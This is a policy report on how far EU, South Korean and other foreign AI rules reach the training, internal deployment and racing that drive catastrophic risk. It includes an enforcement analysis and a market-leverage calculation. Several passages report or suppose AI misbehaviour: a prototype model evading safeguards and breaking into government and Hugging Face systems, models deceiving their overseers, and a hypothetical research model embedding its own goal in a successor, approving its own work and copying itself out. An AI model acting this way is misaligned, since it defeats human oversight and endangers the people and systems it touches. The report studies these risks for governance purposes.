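# Whether foreign transparency rules reach the main sources of catastrophic AI risk

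## The risks, the rules and the disagreement

Foreign transparency rules for AI are laws and codes through which a government requires companies in other countries to document, test and report on the AI models they supply to its residents. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. South Korea has also had a law in force since January 2026. Both apply to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The leading frontier developers are based in the United States and China. The EU and South Korea are non-frontier jurisdictions, meaning that no leading developer is based there, but each can set terms for access to its market.

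This division puts the reach of the rules in doubt. The US government can act directly on an American developer. In June 2026 it placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI policy official in Seoul, later warned that such controls could return at any time. South Korea has no comparable power over what Anthropic builds. It can attach conditions to a sale, which comes late in a model's life.

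American developers face lighter federal rules at home than they do in Europe. President Trump's AI pact of September 2026 leaves technology companies to police themselves, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). Some states have gone further. California requires large developers to publish their approach to safety and protects employees who report dangers. From 2027, New York will require a report of a serious safety incident within 72 hours, according to 김's comparison of the new laws, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (2026). These state laws make it harder to judge the effect of foreign ones, because a developer that publishes a safety document may be doing so as much to comply with California's law as with the EU's.

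### Three sources of catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, or of damage or loss of human control on a comparable scale. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for developers, names four dangers that the makers of the most capable models must always assess. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025), these are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Whether a foreign rule can prevent these harms depends on where in a developer's work the danger arises. This report considers three such sources, or risk drivers.

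Training decisions are one source of catastrophic risk. A developer determines much of what a model can do by choosing its training data, the behaviour to reward and the amount of computing power to use. Suppose a company leaves detailed material on pathogens in the training data because removing it would make the model worse at biology. The finished model can then help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, a later ban on sales won't stop them from using the copy. Harm can also occur during training. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got around its safeguards during training and broke into an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

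Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built, before or without releasing it. The internal use that most worries researchers is AI R&D automation, in which models do the research and engineering that produces their successors. For example, a few hundred copies of an unreleased model might write and review the code that trains the next one. If the model has picked up a goal its developers never intended, it could build that goal into its successor and approve its own work in review. The successor might then gain control of the company's computers, or copy itself elsewhere, before any customer has used it.

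The race between developers makes both of these worse. Suppose two companies are a few weeks apart in development. One finds in testing that its model deceives the people who oversee it, and expects a proper repair to take three months. It ships a quick patch after ten days because it expects to lose customers to its rival otherwise. The rival reasons the same way about a similar fault. Both might prefer that both waited, but neither can count on the other to do so. Utilities and armies then use these models for work where the deception found in testing can kill people on a large scale.

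### Where AI stands in December 2026

The strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Models now work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks with software tools, and they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Inside the leading companies, they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research. These companies also have stronger models than the ones they release, so a regulator who looks only at products sees less advanced technology than the developers' own staff do.

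European officials are aware of this. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, briefed an advisory body on recent capabilities, incidents and AI R&D automation. Uuk also summarised an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories wrote that the newest models, led by Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in incidents where people lost control of the AI.

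### Four kinds of duty

Foreign governments ask developers for four kinds of thing, of which documentation is the most familiar. In the EU, a provider keeps technical records of each model for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. If a provider of the most capable models has signed the Code, it also files a safety framework and a Model Report. In the safety framework, the developer sets out which risks it tests for, what level of risk it accepts and what it does above that level. The Model Report covers a single model's risks and the developer's reasons for proceeding.

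Evaluation duties concern tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The developer may run these tests itself or give access to an evaluator independent of the company. Incident reporting rules in the AI Act require a developer to tell the AI Office of a serious incident, an event involving a model that causes harm of a kind the Act lists. The Code's reporting deadlines can be as short as two days, for harm to critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Deployment conditions are what a developer must or must not do to supply a model, such as protecting it from theft or withdrawing it when the risk grows too high.

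The term "transparency rules" only partly describes the European regime. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks and secure their models, as well as describe them. Signatories of the Code also promise to proceed with development and deployment only when they find the risks acceptable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to reduce a risk, and to restrict or withdraw a model. At least on paper, these powers allow it to change what a company does.

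The name is also misleading because little of the material reaches the public. CSET regretted that signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The Code mostly requires disclosure to a regulator. Rival companies and outside researchers may learn very little from it, which matters for any argument that disclosure will ease or intensify the race.

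### The EU's model rules and their signatories

The AI Act divides models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission considers a model general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video, unless it lacks general abilities (a transcription model, for instance). The Act presumes that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations or more is a systemic-risk model and applies the strictest duties to it. CSET placed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this class, so the class includes models that were already old by 2026. A developer may contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

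Formally, the duties apply from the start of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from its main body of data. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of when it can foresee that it will. But most of the model duties depend on placing on the market, the first supply of a model or system in the EU, and this causes much of the later trouble.

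The rules arrived in stages, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set out:

- On 10 July 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice.
- On 2 August 2025 the duties began to apply to newly supplied models. The Commission could not yet enforce them.
- On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines.
- By 2 August 2027 developers must bring models from before August 2025 into line.

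For the first year, then, the AI Office worked through talks with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which its staff pressed developers to improve how they assess and reduce risk, and says these dialogues are still the Commission's first choice. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Makers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could in principle give it information from inside a developer that no filing contains.

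The Code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few that make systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and explain to the AI Office how it will meet the same duties by other means. The legal protection a signature gives is less clear than early accounts suggested. CSET wrote of a "presumption of conformity", while artificialintelligenceact.eu points out that the Code is not a harmonised standard and so creates no automatic presumption.

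The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists twenty-one companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", as TechInformed reported. That chapter is the one relevant to catastrophic risk, so the partial signature matters little here. Meta refused the whole Code and said that it set Europe on the wrong path. No Chinese developer signed. This gap is serious because the best models with freely downloadable weights are Chinese, and no authority can recall weights once a developer has published them. The Act itself still covers such models if their makers supply them in the EU, because its exemptions for open-source models do not apply to the systemic-risk duties.

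### Rules in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials there presented it as the first national law with safety duties for frontier AI, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The claim is true only if it excludes the EU, which is not a country and whose duties began five months earlier. The Korean test is also far narrower than the EU's. A system must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European figure, use the most advanced technology, and threaten broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. If a system meets all three conditions, its operator must find, assess and reduce risks, set up a process for monitoring and handling incidents, and file the results with the science ministry.

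South Korea's law covers AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets there, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Its penalties are small: a company that fails to label AI-generated content could face a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,400, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. By comparison, the EU's ceiling of 3% of yearly turnover would be $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion. The ministry is also deferring most fines and investigations for at least a year, with exceptions for grave harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Some legislators want the law to go further. In August 2026, Kim Sung-won and nine colleagues proposed that the state itself designate and manage models that endanger national security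 or public safety. Their bill was one of nine amendment bills that 안 (2026) counted over about six weeks in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

Japan and the United Kingdom regulated AI more lightly. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and sets no fines. The United Kingdom had no statute for frontier developers at the end of 2025; its AI Security Institute tested models, some of them before release, by agreement with the companies. Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but it was still pending in the lower house a year later.

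| Jurisdiction | Whom the rules cover | What developers must disclose or test | Penalty | Anything before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, model duties since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties from 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, training-data summary, model evaluations, risk assessment, serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; possible withdrawal of the model | Yes: notice during development; for signatories, a safety framework and Model Report |
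| South Korea: AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | Systems from 10²⁶ operations that also meet the tests of technology and impact | Risk assessment and reduction, incident monitoring, results to the ministry | Up to 30 million won for breaches such as missing labels; most fines deferred | In part: duties span development, for systems that affect Korean users or markets |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act, as passed in 2025 | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperation with government policy; no set tests | None | No |
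| United Kingdom, end of 2025 | No frontier developer by statute | Nothing by law; voluntary tests by the AI Security Institute | None | Only by agreement |
| Brazil, end of 2025 | Nobody yet; bill before the lower house | Nothing yet | None yet | No |

Australia may soon join the first two. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for all frontier companies operating in the country. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that developers would have to permit independent evaluation, report incidents quickly and maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment, with significant penalties for failure. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to make continuing disclosures about their safety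 frameworks. None of this is law yet, and the government still has to settle the thresholds and the timetable. The inclusion of development is notable because the plan responds to the June intrusion, which a model committed before any customer could buy it.

### The disagreement

Researchers and officials disagree about how much such duties can do against a catastrophe. Different people have argued parts of the view that the rules miss the decisions that matter. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that built them, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. In November 2026, with the AI Act in force, EU officials were still warning that fierce competition was leading to the release of powerful models without enough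 safety testing, and were seeking a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

The open letter that Russell joined also criticises the duties themselves, because the most demanding ones rely on what developers declare about their own models. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, made a related point after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. He said the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

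Together, these points make a strong case. A law that applies only once a model is supplied takes effect when training is nearly over, and the company may already have been using the model internally for months. The most a foreign country can do then is shut the developer out of its market, and a developer that fears losing the race may accept that loss. But most of the critics do not conclude that the rules are useless. Russell and his co-signatories ask for full enforcement, up to removing models from the market, and Benifei wants the AI Office to use its powers more actively. They object to weak verification and slow officials, and the EU could fix both without changing when the law's duties begin.

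CSET has put the opposite view most directly, judging that the Code's safety chapter "stands to meaningfully improve current AI safety" if developers adopt it widely. Its argument starts from how poor existing practice was. Reviews it cites found that hardly any developers had defined how much risk they would accept, and in one review fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm such as bioterrorism. A company that hasn't stated its limit can change it at the last minute to suit a launch. The Code requires companies to write the limit down beforehand, so any later change leaves a record that the AI Office can question.

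CSET also argues that the tests the Code requires can protect people outside Europe. A developer applies the Code to a model as a whole, and a training run above 10²⁵ operations costs so much that few companies would build a separate version to escape European rules. But CSET concedes that developers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code by setting a lenient limit in advance and keeping to it, which would prevent very little.

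Much of the dispute therefore depends on timing and on what a developer would have done anyway. Disclosure reaches a source of risk if the filing is due while managers can still change a training run, and if having to justify the run to an official changes their choice. It does not if staff write the filing after the choice is made, or would have run the same tests anyway. Enforcement also matters. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Chloé Touzet expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" and wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Touzet works at SaferAI, which campaigns for active use of the new powers. When those powers took effect, the office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety.

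## What hold a foreign market has over a developer

A foreign regulator gains authority over a developer when the developer sells in its market. The EU can set conditions once a company in San Francisco supplies a model to people in Europe, and it can end that supply if the company breaks them. How far a developer will go to meet the conditions depends on how much it earns in Europe and whether it expects officials to enforce them.

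### From the first sale to the fine

Suppose a Californian company trains a systemic-risk model and opens its API, the interface through which outside software can use the model, to a customer in Lyon. The company has now placed the model on the market and become a provider under the AI Act. Free supply also counts if it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers give nine examples of placing on the market, including a download from a public repository, a chatbot on a website and a phone app. The last example is a company that uses a model in its internal processes, if those processes are essential to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. The Act could therefore cover some models that no customer uses directly.

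A developer's location doesn't exempt it from the EU's rules, and neither does selling through other companies. Suppose a Californian company sells its model only in North America, and a customer in Toronto builds the model into a legal research tool that it offers in Germany. The EU's guidelines treat the Californian company as the model's provider in the EU unless it has excluded the European market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the duties pass to the Toronto firm, which can't change how the model was trained and may be unable to test it properly, and so can do little about the danger.

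The guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act and don't bind the courts. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October 2026, while the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic.

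Before its first sale in the EU, a company from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there, whom the AI Office can contact in addition to the company or instead of it. Under Article 54, a representative who has reason to think the company is breaking its duties must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This would apply, for example, if the representative discovered that the company had reported a test it never ran. But most representatives will probably see only the documents the company sends them, so they will rarely be the first to find a serious problem.

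If officials suspected that the Californian model could help amateurs make a dangerous virus, they would normally start by asking the company for information. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice can expect more of these requests than signatories.

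According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, it can ask for access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 allows the Commission to require changes. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, it can tell a company to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation whenever this is necessary and appropriate, but it can require the company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In the virus example, officials would therefore have to test the model, or have experts test it, before they could demand a better safeguard, and a weak test would leave them without grounds for the demand.

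The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In EU product law, withdrawal stops further supply and recall takes back what customers already have. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both quickly by closing European accounts, but no company can take back weights that customers have downloaded. Neither measure stops the company from selling the model outside the EU or using it to build the next one. Europeans would still be at risk if someone in another country used the model to start an epidemic.

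Many cases may end earlier because the company commits to changes. During talks, it might offer to block certain biology questions and repeat its tests every month. The Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their conduct to avoid a formal finding against them. If the company breaks its promise, the Commission can reopen the case. This may be the Commission's most useful power for catastrophic risk, because officials can obtain a specific safeguard while the model is still in use. However, they need to know enough to recognise a poor offer.

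In an emergency, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this for reasons such as an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, one based on a first look at the evidence, that the company has broken the Act. It therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model whose maker has followed every rule.

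The Commission can back all of these powers with fines. If a provider broke the Act intentionally or through negligence, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine, and steps such as a request for information restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

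Sources differ on the penalty for refusing to cooperate. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request for information or deny access to a model. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page puts both refusals, along with false or misleading answers, under the same ceiling of 3% or €15 million. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which covers companies that mislead national authorities. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

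The difference matters because a lower maximum fine for withholding information would give companies a reason to withhold it. Suppose a company has test results showing a serious breach. If it could be fined at most 1% of turnover for refusing to hand them over and 3% for the breach itself, it might prefer to refuse. Under the actual text, refusing would not lower the maximum fine.

### An illustrative calculation

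A simple example, in which all the numbers are assumed, shows how much delay a developer might accept to stay in a foreign market. A new model adds R a year to the developer's worldwide revenue, the foreign market supplies a share σ of R, and the model sells for T years before a successor replaces it.

Suppose a rule in that market delays the model everywhere by d years, perhaps because the company must change something in training. The delay costs dR in lost sales. Leaving the market costs σRT, which is everything the company would have earned there. The company stays only if the delay is the cheaper of the two:

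dR ≤ σRT, or d ≤ σT

If the market supplies a fifth of revenue (σ = 0.2) and the model sells for a year (T = 1), the company will accept a delay of up to 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If the model earns $10 billion a year, leaving the market would cost the company $2 billion. Each week of worldwide delay would cost about $190 million, so leaving becomes cheaper in the eleventh week.

The result changes a lot with the size of the market and the life of the model:

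| Market's share of revenue | Longest worldwide delay the company accepts if the model sells for a year | If the model sells for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 week | half a week |
| 10% | 5 weeks | 2½ weeks |
| 20% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 30% | 16 weeks | 8 weeks |

A small country acting alone could demand very little that slows a developer down worldwide. The EU could demand more, but its hold on developers weakens as they replace their models faster.

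The company's choice is different if the rule delays only the local sale. That delay costs dσR, because the company loses sales in one market while it sells normally everywhere else. Staying is worthwhile whenever d is less than T, so the company will tolerate a delay almost as long as the model's life. After a nine-month wait, for instance, it can still earn three months of European revenue. A regulator can therefore keep a model out of its own market for a long time without driving the company away. But a local delay gives the company no reason to change its plans elsewhere, and it does little about a danger that arises in training or inside the company.

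The same reasoning favours the regulator when a rule makes the model slightly less profitable without delaying it. Suppose the company has to remove detailed material on pathogens from its training data, which makes the model worse at biology and reduces its worldwide sales by 1%. Complying would cost $100 million and leaving Europe would cost $2 billion, so the company would be unwise to leave. In general, a developer would accept a loss of up to the share σ of its worldwide revenue before leaving became cheaper. A large market therefore gives its regulator strong leverage to require cheap changes to training, but weak leverage to impose long worldwide delays.

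Fines are a weaker threat than exclusion in this example. The maximum fine, three per cent of yearly turnover, equals about 11 days of turnover (0.03 × 365). If the new model brings in all of the company's revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, less than the cost of a two-week delay. A company facing a ten-week delay could save a lot of money by launching on time and paying the fine. If the model were withdrawn from the foreign market for a year, the company would lose a fifth of its sales, which is more than six times the fine.

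This comparison understates what companies with other businesses could lose. The maximum fine is a percentage of a company's whole turnover, which for Google's parent Alphabet includes advertising. Christoph estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. If a new Gemini model earned about €10 billion a year, one maximum fine would take nearly all of that. For a developer that sells only AI, the same percentage would be a much smaller sum.

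The example also leaves out several costs of defying the rule or leaving the market, which could change a company's decision. The Commission might fine the company again if it kept breaking the rule or broke it with its next model. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, but sets no rate for them. A recall in Europe could also frighten customers in other countries, and customers who move to a rival may stay with it for later models.

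The value of leading a race weakens a foreign market's hold over a developer. A developer that launches first may attract investment and staff, or use the income to train a stronger successor sooner. Suppose that each year of lead is worth V on top of ordinary sales. The developer then accepts a worldwide delay only if d(R + V) ≤ σRT. If V is as large as R, the longest delay it would accept in the main example falls from ten weeks to five. A developer that believes the race will decide which company survives might put V much higher, and might then give up the whole European market rather than wait a few weeks.

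### Limits on the use of these powers

The calculation assumes that the Commission will enforce its rules. A developer that expects no action can stay in the market and ignore them.

Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, with about half in the compliance and safety teams. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a June reply to the European Parliament that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

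These staff numbers are small for the work, but few companies have the most capable models. A few dozen specialists could follow each company fairly closely if they had few other tasks. But Christoph explains that the EU's 2026 reform package, the Digital Omnibus, also puts the office in charge of many AI products that developers build on their own models. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The shortage of outside experts who can evaluate a frontier model may be more serious, since the developers want to hire the same people.

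American pressure gives the Commission another reason for caution. In July 2026 it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest digital platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", and The Next Web reports that he threatened "substantial" tariffs. Such tariffs could cost Europe more than the money at stake in any AI case. A tariff of 1% on €100 billion of European exports would come to €1 billion, more than the Google fine, and exporters of cars or medicines would lose sales over a dispute they had no part in.

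The Commission may not retreat under the threat, since it announced the Google fine despite years of complaints from Washington about its digital rules. But the pressure probably affects which cases officials choose. In a trade war, an order to withdraw a model that had attacked European hospitals would be much easier to defend than a dispute over a missing test report. If officials reserve their powers for cases like the hospital attack, they will often act after the harm has occurred.

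Washington can also weaken a foreign market's hold over a developer by restricting exports to it, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026. A country that can't buy a model can't attach conditions to its sale, and a developer that expects another export control will give less weight to future revenue from that country.

The record of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the likely pace of enforcement. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He still considers the early start a success, because companies that had treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once officials asked detailed questions.

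That argument partly applies to AI developers, who also have to answer questions long before they face a fine. But a platform such as X stays much the same for years, while a frontier model may have a successor within months. If a case takes more than a year, the company may have stopped selling the model before the case ends. The Commission can still impose a fine, which may influence how the company builds its next model, but it is too late to reduce the risk from the first one. Interim measures could solve this if officials are willing to impose them on early evidence.

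The Commission still prefers technical talks, which take longer to produce public results. The law firm Wilson Sonsini finds it hard to predict how the AI Office will use its formal powers, and says only that the Office may use them if talks do not resolve its concerns. But the Commission's public tone has become firmer. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. For a developer, even a small chance of losing the European market could matter more than a likely but modest fine. A 10% chance of losing $2 billion in sales is an expected loss of $200 million, two-thirds of the maximum fine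 in the example above.

### Products withheld from Europe

Recent launches give some evidence of how companies respond to European conditions they dislike. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that its rebuilt voice assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's new software. The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to give rival assistants comparable access to its devices. Apple argued that this would endanger users and proposed an intermediary program to give other assistants safe access to the same features. It wanted 18 months to introduce the program while Siri AI was already available, but the Commission refused.

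The two sides blame each other. Regnier said that Apple had been unable to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards (Pixel Envy, *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*). Virkkunen and Apple's Tim Cook discussed the matter on 30 June (Stanciuc, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, 2026), but the assistant remained blocked. Neither side had given way by October, when AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) reported that the assistant was still missing and that Apple was also keeping a new device, the HomeView, out of the EU.

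Apple stayed in Europe and withheld Siri AI from only some of its customers there. *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (Mayo, 2026) reports that the assistant was still due to launch in the EU on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, which the access rule doesn't cover. Apple could therefore divide its product by device within a single market, and keep most of its European revenue while refusing the condition it disliked.

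Google has also kept an AI product out of Europe. In July 2026 it extended Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a person's browser and saved passwords to run errands, to more than 160 countries, but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria (Constantin, 2026, *Google adds three features to its AI plans*). Europeans pay the same subscription prices without getting the feature. Google gave no reason for the exclusions. The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it doesn't apply in the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Competition law may have played a part, because Google was weeks away from having to give rival assistants on Android phones the same abilities.

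Both cases concern assistants with deep access to a person's device, and the known dispute is over competition, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. But they resemble the local delay in the calculation, because the companies released their products in other countries and gave up some European sales, while European users went without. Withholding a product may also be a way to bargain, because customers who miss a feature might complain to their governments.

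Anthropic's Mythos is a case closer to catastrophic risk, and there the developer did give way. The EU spent months asking for access to the model before Anthropic agreed to share it in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic also offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission could not yet compel developers, but Anthropic knew that it would have that power in August. Giving officials access to an existing model costs a developer little in sales and doesn't have to delay its next launch. Opening an iPhone to rival assistants affects Apple's business much more. The two outcomes fit the calculation, in which a company accepts conditions that cost it little and resists those that cost it a lot. The months of waiting were still a serious loss, because European officials had to judge the danger of Mythos largely from what others told them.

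### The Brussels effect

These cases support the objection that a foreign market has little hold over a developer. A company can delay a local launch, switch off a feature or leave, and continue as before at home. The usual reply is that a company with one global product often builds it to suit the strictest large market, because separate versions cost too much. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A carmaker that has to design a cleaner engine for Europe may fit it to cars everywhere if a second production line would cost more than it saved. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market with strict rules and officials able to enforce them, customers who can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to split into separate versions. The last condition is the most doubtful for AI models.

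The pathogen example shows when a developer would keep a single version. Removing the material for everyone would cost the company $100 million in lost sales. Removing it only from a separate European version would cost $20 million, because Europe is a fifth of the market, and so save $80 million. But if making that version required training a second model from scratch, the company would almost certainly spend more than it saved. It would then remove the material from its only model, and the European rule would make people in Texas safer too.

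Several of the EU's demands have effects outside Europe. A thief can attack any copy of a model's weights, so a developer that secures them to comply with European law has to protect every copy. Test results also apply to the model wherever it runs. If a test in preparation for a European launch reveals that the model deceives its overseers, the developer's American staff will know too, and they would find it difficult to ignore. CSET used similar reasoning to argue that the Code of Practice could protect people outside Europe.

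The Brussels effect fails when the company can meet a rule after training. It might leave the pathogen material in the model and filter answers to European accounts. The filter could cost a few million dollars, far less than the $80 million the company would save by treating Europe separately. Europeans would have some protection from misuse through their own accounts, but a user in another country could still get the dangerous answers, and so could a thief who stole the weights, which would come without the filter. Whether the Brussels effect changes training depends on how regulators word the duty and what evidence they accept. If they accept a regional filter, most developers will probably choose one.

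Launch dates are even easier to split by market. A developer can open a model to Americans in March and to Europeans in June by checking where each account is registered. As the calculation showed, it will prefer this to a worldwide delay in almost every case. So a European duty that takes three months to fulfil will rarely slow the global race, unless the company wants a single launch date for its own reasons, for example because a multinational customer insists on using the same model in all its offices.

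Some developers can avoid a foreign market's influence altogether. A Chinese company that publishes its weights may earn nothing in Europe and have no office or bank account there from which the Commission could collect a fine. The AI Act may cover its model, but the company loses little by ignoring the Act. An American developer that keeps its most dangerous model for its own researchers also has no European sales of that model to lose. Its other products still earn money in Europe, which gives officials some influence, but they would need a legal basis for connecting those sales to a model the company doesn't sell.

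Other governments could strengthen the effect by making the same demands. On the assumptions above, three markets that each supply 10% of a developer's revenue together have as much hold as one that supplies 30%, enough to make a worldwide delay of almost 16 weeks cheaper than leaving all three. This works only if a single change satisfies all of them. If South Korea, Australia and the EU each ask for a different two-month test, and the company has to run the tests one after another, it faces a six-month delay and may leave whichever market is worth the least.

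## What the rules require before and during training

A developer makes many of its most dangerous choices about a model months before anyone can buy it. The AI Act and the Code of Practice contain duties for this period, but most of them require the developer to gather and record information.

### From the training plan to the sale

Suppose a Californian company that has signed the Code's safety chapter is planning its first systemic-risk model. On 1 February 2027 it works out that training will take 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the AI Act's threshold. Pre-training will start on 1 March and last 100 days, and the company wants to sell the model in the EU from 1 September.

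The company's earliest duty is to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its compute before the large pre-training run begins, since it has to reserve the computers well in advance. The company must give notice within two weeks of that estimate, which means by 15 February. Waiting until the run reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would gain it very little time, because that happens at the end of the run's second day.

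Under the guidelines, the notice should include the expected compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company estimated it. It doesn't need to include what data the company will use or what behaviour it will reward. If the company contests the classification, the Commission will not accept planned safeguards as a reason for an exemption.

The rules for counting compute may leave one gap. A company must count the compute it uses for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including samples it discards. But it need not count a parent model's training compute when it distills the parent, meaning it trains a smaller model to imitate it. The company could therefore use 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a parent that it keeps for its own staff, and sell a distilled model that falls below the threshold. The Commission might object that the two are one model, since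 its guidelines treat whatever a company develops from a large pre-training run as part of the same model.

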